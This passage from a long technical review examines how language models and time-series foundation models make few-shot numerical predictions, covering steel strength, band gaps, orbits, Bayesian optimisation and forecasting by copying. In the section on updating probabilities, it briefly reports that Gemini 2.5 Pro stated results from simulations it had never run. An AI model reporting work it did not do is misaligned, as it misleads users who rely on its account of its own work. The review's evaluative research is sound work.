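Here *c* = 60²/30² = 4 and $\bar y$ = 489.5, so the answer is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5)/6 = 503.2. If the description were accurate to 10 instead of 30, *c* would be 36 and the answer would be 508.9.

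To find out how much a model gained from the description, Nguyen and colleagues counted how many extra examples would have reduced its error equally:

| Predictor | *c* = 4, no reasoning | *c* = 4, reasoning | *c* = 36, no reasoning | *c* = 36, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 35 |

A Bayesian predictor scored 3.5 and 34.6. Without reasoning, the models benefited far too little from a precise description. With reasoning, these three models were almost perfect, but gpt-oss-20b still made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies to prompts with descriptions.

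Lei and Cooper's results may therefore understate how well newer models use a description when they can reason. But Nguyen and colleagues' prompts stated the uncertainty as a number, which turned the task into a calculation. Reasoning brought no substantial gain with Ma and colleagues' prompts, which contained only variable names. Nguyen and colleagues' results also depended on the exact wording. When they replaced the formal sentence with "about *m*, give or take τ", Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated the described mean in 71% of the replies where it reasoned first. The informal wording is ambiguous, which justified some change in the replies but usually didn't justify ignoring the examples.

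A description that might be wrong is worth much less than a reliable one. Nguyen and colleagues calculated this for linear regression with *d* inputs when little else is known about the task. Before the predictor has seen any examples, a reliable description is worth about *c* + *d* + 1 examples. A description with only a probability *p* of being about the right task is worth about *p*²*d* examples, however precise it is. With five inputs and *c* = 100, a reliable description is worth about 106 examples and a 90% reliable one about 4. The gap is this large because nothing in the prompt yet shows whether the description is right, so the best predictor has to allow for both possibilities. Examples provide evidence of which is true, and in a similar case the 90% reliable description was worth 83.5 further examples once the predictor had seen 100.

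Some models can make this check if they reason. Nguyen and colleagues added a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, and said how the mean had been drawn in that case. This warning lowered the Bayesian value of the *c* = 36 description from 34.6 examples to 5.0. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol scored 4.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 5.0, but both scored about 1 without it.

### Asking for values separately or all at once

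Drawing a predicted curve requires predictions at many inputs. Lei and Cooper compared asking for each value in a separate prompt with asking for all of them in one list, where the model predicts each value from text that includes its earlier predictions. They gave the models two examples from a bell curve or a logistic (S-shaped) curve and collected 50 sets of answers per condition.

Even when the model produced each answer separately, without access to the others, the answers formed coherent curves. For bell curves, the predictions rarely rose above about 1 and often put the two examples on opposite sides of the peak, though two points alone don't justify either assumption. A warning that many functions could still fit made the separate answers more varied where the data constrained them less, but had a much smaller effect on answers given in lists. An irrelevant warning about the colour,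 texture and smell of food had little effect on the separate answers.

Their constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of the *N* predictions that could lie on some curve in the consistent set, within a small tolerance:

$$\text{CSR}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{some } f\in\mathcal H \text{ has } f(x_j)=\hat y_j\big]$$

With the two examples at 0.5, a prediction of 0.75 at *x* = 0 passes, but 0.4 fails because any bell curve through both points must be higher than 0.5 between them. The CSR was lower for lists of values than for separate answers. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors that carry over from one value to the next, which leave the curve smooth but make it drift away from the examples and the stated family.

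However, the CSR checks predictions one at a time. A prediction of 0.75 at *x* = 0 passes, and so does 0.45 at *x* = 2, but no single bell curve contains both, because a peak of 0.75 implies 0.15 at *x* = 2. The CSR therefore doesn't measure the main advantage of lists, which is that their values can fit together.

This advantage matters when a decision depends on several predictions. Suppose an engineer wants to know the difference in strength between two alloys, and each strength is predicted with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25) = 7.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to √(25 + 25 − 45) = 2.2. Separate queries treat the errors as independent, so they can't represent this correlation.

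Requeima and colleagues found in 2024 that predicting values in sequence worked better than predicting them independently, giving the true values a higher log-likelihood in every order they tried. This doesn't contradict Lei and Cooper's result, because each prediction in a likelihood calculation follows the true earlier values, so mistakes can't build up as they do when a model continues from its own answers.

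Models also contradict themselves less when they answer related questions together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked the answers against basic rules of probability. When they asked in separate chats, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. Separate queries are better if each value must agree with the examples, but they can produce answers that can't all be true.

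### Is the model least certain where the data leave most open?

A lucky guess can be accurate even when many other values were equally possible. Lei and Cooper therefore tested whether uncertainty was highest where the consistent curves disagreed most. To measure disagreement, they drew many random curves from the family, kept those that passed close to the examples, and computed the variance *v*(*x*) of the remaining curves at each query. The width is a poor measure of disagreement because it counts extremely broad, almost flat bells, which make it 0.5 at both *x* = 2 and *x* = 4 in the bell-curve example.

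They measured the model's uncertainty *u*(*x*) in two ways, as the variance of repeated answers and as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Uncertainty alignment is Spearman's rank correlation between *u* and *v* across the queries. For the three bell curves in the table, a model with perfect alignment would be least certain at *x* = 0 and most certain at *x* = 4.

With a neutral prompt, alignment was often weak or even negative. Warning the model that many functions could fit the data improved alignment for separate queries but did much less for lists. Even perfect alignment doesn't mean the uncertainties are the right size, because a model whose stated uncertainties are all a thousand times too small gets the same score. The measure can help a user decide where to collect more data, but the user can't get an error bar from it.

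### Confidence as evidence arrives

Lei and Cooper also gave the models 20 examples one at a time and asked for predictions at 41 inputs after each. Confidence typically fell at first and later recovered. It reached its low point earlier when the most informative examples came first. When those examples came last, confidence stayed high for longer while the predictions hardly changed. A contradictory example caused a sudden loss of accuracy, which recovered least when the example appeared near the end.

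An additional exact observation can only rule out curves. Lei and Cooper therefore argue that confidence falls because the model revises its beliefs, not because the data allow more curves. That is right, but such a revision can be rational. Suppose one curve has a probability of 90% and two others have 5% each. If the next example rules out the first, the other two rise to 50% each, so confidence in the best curve drops from 90% to 50% even though fewer curves remain. The Gaussian process that Lei and Cooper used for comparison can't show this effect because they fixed its kernel, so its uncertainty depends only on where the examples are, not on their values.

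The language models' dependence on the order of the examples is harder to defend. They could make different predictions when the same 20 points were reordered, while the Gaussian process reached the same final state in any order.

Reasoning and tools can improve this kind of updating too. In another test by Filbry and colleagues, models received experimental results and the exact rules for updating the probabilities of eight invented protein classes. Without reasoning, they gave the true class a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but matched the program once it could execute code.

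### Effects on the choice of experiments

An inaccurate prediction can waste an experiment. In Bayesian optimisation, a surrogate model (a predictor that takes fewer resources to run than the experiment it stands in for) predicts each candidate's result. The software tests candidates that look promising or uncertain, adds the results to the data, and repeats. Lei and Cooper used language models as surrogates and measured regret, the gap between the best possible result and the best one found so far.

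The researchers first used the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs, without naming it in the prompt. With separate queries, GPT-4o did better than a Gaussian process. They then moved the optimum and chose starting points where the new function still resembled the old one, and GPT-4o lost its advantage. This suggests that it had relied on a familiar shape. GPT-4o did better on the altered function when the researchers warned it that many surfaces could fit the data.

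Reasoning models may rely less on their initial assumptions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models discarded most of their prior beliefs after the first step, but none of the setups matched the best statistical model on average.

Lei and Cooper's second problem was choosing settings for XGBoost, a machine-learning program. Separate queries led to faster early progress than lists, but the final regrets were almost identical, at 0.0107 and 0.0108. SMAC3, an established optimiser, did better, with a final regret of 0.0043.

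The third problem was to choose the thickness and porosity of a battery's positive electrode from 200 simulated designs. The score rewarded high energy density during both slow and fast discharge. GPT-5.4 received the variable names, the battery context and the scoring formula. One version of the prompt added that low porosity helps during slow discharge, and that porosity and transport through the electrode matter more during fast discharge. Each method started with three designs and could test up to 20 more. The table shows the average final regret over ten runs, where the best design had a score of 1.21:

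| Method | Final regret |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with physics guidance | 0.050 |
| SMAC3 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 without the guidance | 0.131 |
| TPE, another standard optimiser | 0.228 |
| Random search | 0.270 |
| Gaussian process | 0.272 |

GPT-5.4 with the guidance found the best design in eight of ten runs, SMAC3 in six, and GPT-5.4 without the guidance in five. Random search would find it in about one on average. According to the paper's main text, both GPT-5.4 prompts performed best, but SMAC3 had lower final regret than GPT-5.4 without the guidance. The gap between SMAC3 and the guided version is too small to separate them with ten runs. The physics guidance probably helped GPT-5.4, although eight successes against five could be chance.

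## What do models predict when the examples are unlike the query?

Lei and Cooper found that models can give sensible predictions far beyond the examples when the prompt names the right family of functions. Materials scientists usually can't name one. For example, no simple formula gives the strength of a steel from its composition, so a model has to rely on the examples and on what it learned about steel in training. In *Evaluating the performance and robustness of LLMs in materials science Q&A*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much predictions depend on whether the examples resemble the steel in question.

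### Nearest, random and farthest steels

Wang and colleagues used a public dataset that lists the composition and yield strength of 312 steels. Yield strength is the stress, in megapascals (MPa), at which a metal starts to deform permanently. They gave seven models, released between late 2023 and early 2025, prompts containing 5 to 25 examples and told them to reply with a single number. In the sample they print, a steel that is mostly iron, cobalt and chromium has a yield strength of 1,314.2 MPa.

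They represented each steel by its proportions of elements and compressed these into fewer variables with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. They then measured the straight-line distance from each query to the other steels and used the nearest steels, the farthest ones, or a random selection as examples in the prompt. For comparison, they also predicted strength from the same examples by averaging their strengths (nearest-neighbour averaging) and by training random forests.

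When the examples were the steels most similar to the query, averaging them became less accurate as their number grew, because each additional steel was less similar to it. The language models became more accurate, and all of them beat averaging once they had more than five examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat the random forests. With 25 examples, its mean absolute error was 80.5 MPa, about 6% of the strength of the steel in the sample prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were doing more than averaging their examples. The result rules out a plain average, but an average weighted toward the closer steels could also have avoided losing accuracy as examples were added.

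The best conventional method on this dataset, TPOT-Mat, has an error of 79.9 MPa after training on 80% of the data, or about 250 steels. Claude's 25 examples were the nearest steels, apparently chosen from all the others in the dataset, a pool at least as large as TPOT-Mat's training set. This approach therefore requires measurements of many more than 25 steels. A laboratory with only 25 measurements is closer to the random setting. There, the models' errors fell as examples were added, and Claude and GPT-4o beat the random forests when given enough examples, but Claude was less accurate than with the nearest steels.

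When the examples were the steels farthest from the query, errors were high, and adding more examples did not clearly reduce them. Most of the language models did worse than both averaging and the random forests. Claude did slightly better than the random forests, but its error was still high.

This pattern is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that could recall a steel's strength would not need similar steels in the prompt. The dataset has been public since at least 2020, so the models may still have seen it in training.

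### The same strength for different steels

Wang and colleagues then plotted Claude's predictions against the true strengths. When the examples were the 25 steels farthest from the query, many predictions lay on a few horizontal lines because Claude kept predicting the same few strengths for different steels, a pattern called mode collapse. Mode collapse was weaker with random examples and weakest with the nearest ones.

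The researchers suggest that Claude fell back on "safe" values from its training when the examples were of little use. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that the experiment gave many queries the same examples. Suppose eleven steels differ only in their chromium content, which runs from 0% to 10% in steps of one percentage point. If each query comes with the three steels farthest from it, every query from 0% to 3% gets the steels with 8%, 9% and 10%, and every query from 7% to 10% gets those with 0%, 1% and 2%. Something similar probably happened with the real steels, since a few unusual compositions are far from almost everything else. Any method that relies on its examples, even a plain average, would then repeat its predictions. Giving every query the same 25 random steels would show how much of the repetition comes from sharing examples and how much from their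 distance.

A query can also be far from the examples and still lie within their range. In the chromium example, a steel with 5% chromium is far from those with 0% and 10% but lies between them. So the farthest setting tests how models predict from dissimilar examples, and only some of its queries require extrapolating beyond the examples in the prompt.

Whatever its cause, mode collapse is a warning sign that a check of individual predictions would miss. Take four steels and two invented models:

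| | Steel 1 | Steel 2 | Steel 3 | Steel 4 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength (MPa) | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,900 | |
| Model A | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 200 |
| Model B | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,900 | 2,100 | 200 |

Every prediction in the table is a plausible strength for a steel, and both models have the same error. But model B ranks the steels correctly, and subtracting 200 from each of its answers would make them exactly right. Model A's answers contain no information about which steel is stronger, so no correction can recover the ranking. Someone who asked model A about only one steel would have no way to detect this problem.

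Repeating a value isn't always a mistake. If the examples give no information about the query, the guess with the smallest expected absolute error is the median of the plausible strengths, which is the same for every such query. But a reader can't tell from "1,600" alone whether the model inferred it from the composition or lacked relevant information. Wang and colleagues propose using repetition to decide where to run the next experiment. That is reasonable, but they did not test it, and users would have to allow for strengths that really do recur in the data.

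### Mixed units and a sentence about the wrong material

Wang and colleagues also edited the text of 113 multiple-choice questions from a first-year materials course. Mixing units lowered the accuracy of all three models they tested. It was the most damaging edit for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, though that model still often scored above 90% across the edits. For GPT-3.5, the most damaging edit was adding materials science facts that weren't needed for the answer. The results show only that the models could mishandle quantities in text, because the questions were not few-shot prediction tasks.

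A separate test used LLM-Prop, a small language model with an added output layer. Other researchers had fine-tuned it to predict a crystal's band gap from a written description. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, measured in electronvolts (eV). LLM-Prop's average error was 0.286 eV on the original descriptions and 0.287 eV with irrelevant text added. Shuffling the sentences raised the error to 0.323 eV. Adding one sentence from another material's description raised it to 0.398 eV, 39% above the error on the original descriptions.

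The 13% increase from shuffling is a better measure of prompt sensitivity than the 39% figure for the added sentence, because reordering the sentences doesn't change what they state about the crystal. The added sentence gives false information about the crystal, which is relevant to the task and might also mislead a human expert. LLM-Prop may be easier to mislead than an expert because its software replaces all numbers in the description with a placeholder, which removes bond lengths that might have exposed the contradiction.

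### Molecules and crystals

Similar examples help on other materials too. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026) compares a language model, with and without retrieved examples, to specialised models. Retrieval cut the error for bulk modulus (resistance to compression) by 57%, to within 14% of the specialised model's. It cut the error for formation energy by 56%, but the remaining error was still almost nine times the specialised model's.

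Unhelpful examples can be worse than none. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, gave nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families either no examples, 60 random ones or 1,000. The models had to predict the energy that holds a molecule's atoms together, its solubility, or how readily it dissolves in fat. The largest models did better with 1,000 examples than with none in eight of nine cases, but did worse with 60 than with none in about half. Busch and colleagues infer that the models struggle to combine a few examples with what they already know.

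The prompts may have contributed. The models had to answer directly when given no examples, but the prompts with examples included instructions to find similar molecules, rank them and compute a weighted average. Sixty random molecules may not include a close match to the query, so these instructions could replace a good guess with an average of poor matches. A close match is more likely among 1,000. Testing 60 examples without these instructions would have separated the two explanations.

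The study scored predictions by their correlation with the true values, which ignores the size of the errors. A model that predicted twice every true value would score a perfect 1. Without examples, the largest models' solubility predictions had correlations of 0.85 to 0.90, so the models ranked molecules roughly correctly, but their predicted values may still have been inaccurate.

A harder test removes a whole chemical family from the examples. Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026) did this in *MOTIF* with 753 two-dimensional halide perovskites, layered crystals whose band gaps depend strongly on the organic molecules between the layers. They divided the crystals into six families according to these molecules and predicted the band gaps in each family from the other five. The best method that asked a language model for the band gap had an average error of 0.461 eV, compared with 0.122 eV for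 a combination of nearest-neighbour averaging and boosted trees, a relative of random forests. The language model did worst on the cycloalkyl and phenyl families (0.658 and 0.644 eV), which differed most from the rest.

The language model was more useful when asked for categories instead of band gaps. It sorted the organic molecules by properties such as size and flexibility, and conventional software kept only the groupings that improved predictions within the training data. This lowered the average error from 0.122 to 0.111 eV, though the error rose for two of the six families. The language model apparently had useful information about which molecules are alike, even though it could not use that information to predict band gaps accurately.

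Examples can also show an unfamiliar relation between inputs and outputs. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (2026) reports that seven language models predicted molecular weight almost perfectly but did worse on nonlinear transformations of it. The transformations affected conventional methods less. Molecular weight is easy to calculate from a written formula by adding up the atomic weights, but to predict a transformed weight, a model must also learn the transformation from the examples.

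### Consistent answers that are wrong

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, found that asking a model the same question several times can give false reassurance about its predictions. They tested 25 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on two numerical tasks and two tasks with verbal answers. In the numerical tasks, the models predicted a material's band gap or its dielectric constant (how strongly the material weakens an electric field inside it) from its chemical formula. The prompts contained no examples.

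The researchers ran each prompt ten times and computed the entropy of the answers,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave answer *i*. If all ten runs agree, *H* is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.3. On the verbal tasks, models without fine-tuning were usually wrong and gave varying answers. On the numerical tasks they were also inaccurate but often gave nearly the same number each time, which Venugopal and colleagues call "confident hallucination". GPT-4.1 had the lowest band-gap error of these models, with a root mean square error (which gives large errors extra weight) of 1.3 eV. Llama-2-13B's was 2.2 eV.

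Some of this consistency comes from the researchers' temperature setting of 0.1, which raises the probability of every token to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one digit a probability of 60% and another 40%, the first will appear in 98% of runs. Ten identical answers therefore don't show that the model was nearly certain. The temperature can't by itself explain why verbal answers varied more, because it was the same for them.

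Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. Five runs of 1.5 eV and five of 1.6 eV have the same entropy as five of 1.5 eV and five of 6 eV. This may be why fine-tuning affected entropy so erratically. Fine-tuning roughly halved GPT-4o's band-gap error but doubled its entropy, while it reduced Zephyr-7B's entropy by 92%. Venugopal and colleagues suggest that entropy on numerical tasks partly reflects how a model formats its numbers.

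A model can give consistent answers across runs of one prompt without repeating answers across different materials, and vice versa, so these are separate warning signs. The steel experiment varied the query and found repeated answers. Venugopal and colleagues kept the query fixed, so their result doesn't show whether the models predicted the same band gap for different materials.

A model's written answer can also be less accurate than a prediction made from its internal vectors. In three fine-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, a simple regression on these vectors predicted band gaps at least as well as the written answers did. The regression is not a general fix, however, because its error for dielectric constants was about three times that of the written answers. It failed mainly on materials with unusually high values.

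### Forecasting by copying the past

A related behavior is easier to study in time-series foundation models. These are networks trained on a large collection of time series, which can then forecast new ones without further training. In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) noticed that one of them, Chronos, often forecast by finding an earlier stretch of the series that resembled the most recent values and copying what followed it. They wrote a short program that does only this and compared it with the foundation models.

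Suppose the series so far is

1.0, 3.0, 7.0, 4.0, 2.0, 5.0, 1.1, 3.2

and the program compares stretches of two values. The most recent stretch is (1.1, 3.2). The program computes its distance from each earlier pair, leaving out the most recent ones so that it doesn't match the series with itself. The pair (1.0, 3.0) is closest, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, and the next best, (2.0, 5.0), is at 2.01. After (1.0, 3.0) the series continued with 7.0, 4.0, 2.0 and 5.0, so those are the next four predictions. When the program reaches the end of the recorded values, it repeats the copied stretch.

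Zhang and Gilpin tested this on 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. With 512 past values, copying was more accurate than every foundation model they tried, and took about a million times less computation than Chronos. They also used four more complex datasets. The table shows the mean absolute error over the next 50 steps for copying and three of the six foundation models:

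| Data | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.213 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.004 |

The differences for turbulence and heart recordings are small compared with the variation between series. Chronos also beat copying when the past was short, partly because it continues local trends well, so copying is not its only strategy.

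The tests favour copying because these systems keep returning close to earlier states, so a longer record contains better matches. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error should shrink in proportion to $L^{-1/d}$, where *L* is the length of the record and *d* is the dimension of the region the system moves through. If *d* is 2, halving the error takes a record four times as long.

Copying fails when a series moves outside its earlier range, because it can only predict values that have already occurred. The falling ball's last recorded distance is 122.5 metres. If the program matches single values, it finds the closest earlier distance, 78.4 metres, and copies the value that followed it, 122.5 metres. It therefore predicts 122.5 metres at six seconds and at every later time, as if the ball had stopped in mid-air.

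The limit depends on what the program copies. The ball fell 14.7, 24.5, 34.3 and 44.1 metres in successive seconds after the first, each distance 9.8 metres longer than the one before. Copying that increase gives a next step of 53.9 metres and the correct total distance at six seconds, 176.4 metres. So a program can predict new values by copying a quantity that stays constant, but it has to find that quantity first. Zhang and Gilpin leave drifting or growing series for future work.

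Among foundation models that don't copy, many forecasts of chaotic systems soon flattened out at the average. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, trace this to training. TimesFM learned by minimising squared errors, which favours the mean of the possible outcomes. Chronos treats ranges of values as tokens and learns their probabilities, as a language model does, so it can predict one of those outcomes instead of their mean. When a series jumped at random between 0 and 1, TimesFM's forecasts moved towards 0.5, while Chronos predicted either 0 or 1.

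If 0 and 1 are the only possible states, 0.5 is a non-physical output, but its expected absolute error is no worse than that of guessing a state. Predicting 0.5 is always off by 0.5, while a guess is off by 1 in half of cases. Predicting 0.5 has a lower expected squared error, 0.25 compared with 0.5.

### Do language models copy too?

Zhang and Gilpin suggest that language models may forecast in a similar way. Transformers trained on text develop attention heads, called induction heads, that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, these heads make "B" more likely. Several of them could match and copy a longer stretch. This is a plausible explanation for why language models can forecast series, but the experiments above tested time-series models and a copying program, not general language models.

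Evidence suggests that language models do more than copy, at least near the examples. Akata and colleagues found that Qwen-3 models came much closer to the true values than copying the nearest example would, and Claude's predictions for steel improved with examples that made a plain average less accurate. A language model can also write a number that isn't in its prompt, so it doesn't have the copying program's hard limit.

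Claude repeated answers when its examples were the steels farthest from the query. It could have been copying strengths from the prompt, settling on a central value, or following a habit learned in training. Checking whether the repeated strengths appeared among the 25 examples would help distinguish these explanations. Copying would be the easiest to fix, because better examples would give the model better values to copy.

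## Does a model that predicts physical data well use the physical law?

Zhang and Gilpin's copying program forecast chaotic systems without any information about their equations, so a model can predict physical data well without using a physical law. Using the law matters when the question or the conditions change. Kepler's ellipses give a planet's future positions, while Newton's laws also give the force on the planet and the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

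*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws. A known law makes a useful test because success on it would justify more trust in a model's predictions where nobody knows the truth, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

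Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They converted the positions into tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next tokens. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that of a baseline that repeats the last known position.

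They then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for two masses at distance *r*. In the first test, they gave it the force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own eight planets, and its predictions for the other points were poor. The second test covered the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. The researchers took five samples of the network's predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each, a search for a short formula that fits the numbers. Newton's law never came out:

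| Sample | Best formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

For comparison, an "oracle" was given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted from the two most similar labelled cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

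Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes force from an orbit in only one way. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. More likely, no short formula describes the network's predictions, so the search returned a different poor fit for each sample.

The second test was also harder for the network than for the oracle. A light planet's orbit doesn't depend on its own mass, so the mass can't be inferred from the planet's positions, yet the force on the planet is proportional to it. The researchers partly corrected for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data, whereas the oracle received the masses directly. The first test avoids the problem because they scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was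 1, which cancels the masses. A repeat also avoids it, because they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula from that repeat was *m*₁/exp(*r*), which does fall with distance, but far too fast at long range.

### The inductive bias probe

Forces are only one quantity that depends on Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues tested for the theory more generally by examining the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when many fit the data. If a network has learned a theory, its predictions from little data should depend only on the state, the information the theory treats as relevant. For a planet and its star, the state consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity.

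One of their simpler test cases is a walk along a line of five positions. Each walk starts at position 1, and each move goes right (R), goes left (L) or stays put (S). The state is the current position, so "R" and "RRL" lead to the same state, position 2, while "RR" and "RSR" both lead to position 3. The probe works as follows:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to each position at random, and label a small set of walks with the value of their final position.
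2. Fine-tune the network on these labelled walks. (With a language model, the examples could go in the prompt.)
3. Collect its predictions for other walks.
4. Repeat with new random labels, each time starting from the original network. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of walks.

The probe doesn't count right answers, because a small dataset can leave several answers open. It checks only whether the pattern of predictions fits the theory. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for walk *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, and let φ(*x*) be the state. The first score, R-IB, measures whether the network respects states. It is the chance of equal predictions for two walks that end in the same state:

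$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

The second, D-IB, measures whether it distinguishes them:

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Here are three invented networks. Each cell lists a network's predictions after four different datasets:

| Network's guesses depend on | "R" | "RRL" | "RR" | "RSR" | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
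| Position | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last move | 0101 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1 | 0 |

The third network has a perfect R-IB because it always gives equal states the same predictions, so the second score is necessary. Even the first network has a D-IB of only 0.5, since two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

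On the five-position line, every network tested always predicted a legal next move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory, scored better, at 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, 99.9% of the transformer's moves were legal, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62.

The training task probably explains some of this. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow the same three moves, so a network can predict legal moves without telling them apart. In both games, the networks were worse at separating states that had the same legal moves. A network trained to reconstruct Othello boards often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

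For orbits, where states vary continuously, the probe measures the distance between two of the network's predictions and compares it with the distance between the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

A network with a low score may still have learned something useful about the state. Training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more pieces, but left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB. Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores do better on such new tasks, and cite correlations of up to 0.97 between performance and R-IB/(1 − D-IB). They report only the size of these correlations, not the sign. Their published values give a correlation of −0.96 for accuracy at judging which colour leads along the edge of the board, so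 networks with higher ratios were less accurate on that task. One outlier causes much of this correlation, but it stays negative without the outlier.

### Language models with ten force values

The orbit network had not been trained on physics textbooks, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five simulated solar systems. Each prompt listed a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time and stated that the planet orbited a sun at the origin. For ten of those points, it also gave an "outcome", which was the force but was not labeled as such. The models then had to list all 450 outcomes, with no limit on how long they could reason first.

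In the sample prompt, the models could have noticed that the outcome multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is nearly constant. At the coordinates (−26.06, −7.01), the squared distance is 728.3 and the outcome is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵, so the product is 0.02118. At (−26.04, −7.08), the product is 0.02119, a difference that rounding of the coordinates can explain. The masses are constant within one system, so a model that recognises the inverse-square law needs only one known outcome to predict the rest. At the last point, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the predicted outcome is 0.02118/656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

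Most of the models' predictions were poor. The symbolic regressions produced simpler formulas than they did for the orbit network, but not the true law. This test is more relevant to few-shot prediction than the main experiment, because the examples were in the prompt and hidden masses can't explain the failure. However, the models had to write out 450 calculated values, and a model may have inferred the law but used a shortcut to fill in the list. Asking for one value, or letting the models run code, would have distinguished this from a failure to infer the law. The test also covered only five systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

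Language models also seem unreliable at discovering physical laws, which is a different skill from applying familiar ones. *NewtonBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 324 tasks that required discovering altered physical laws, and describes their ability as "clear but fragile".

### Which built-in assumptions change the outcome?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) attribute the orbit network's failure partly to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from data.

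Liu and colleagues used linear regression to predict the coordinate from each token's vector in the published network, and got an *R*² of 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. They argue that a network that represents coordinates this imprecisely can't compute distances, let alone forces. But the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had more precise information about them than a linear regression on the token vectors could find.

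Fewer bins would produce a better map. In small experiments with sine waves, the error of the map, 1 − *R*², grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

The alternative to bins is to give the network plain numbers, but small errors then build up because each prediction becomes an input for the next. In Liu and colleagues' first attempt, simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network less sensitive to its own errors, and it then predicted better than the best networks with bins.

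Even so, the network didn't represent forces precisely until the researchers also cut its context, the number of earlier positions it could use, from 100 to two. Two positions are enough for Newton's method if the time step Δ*t* is short:

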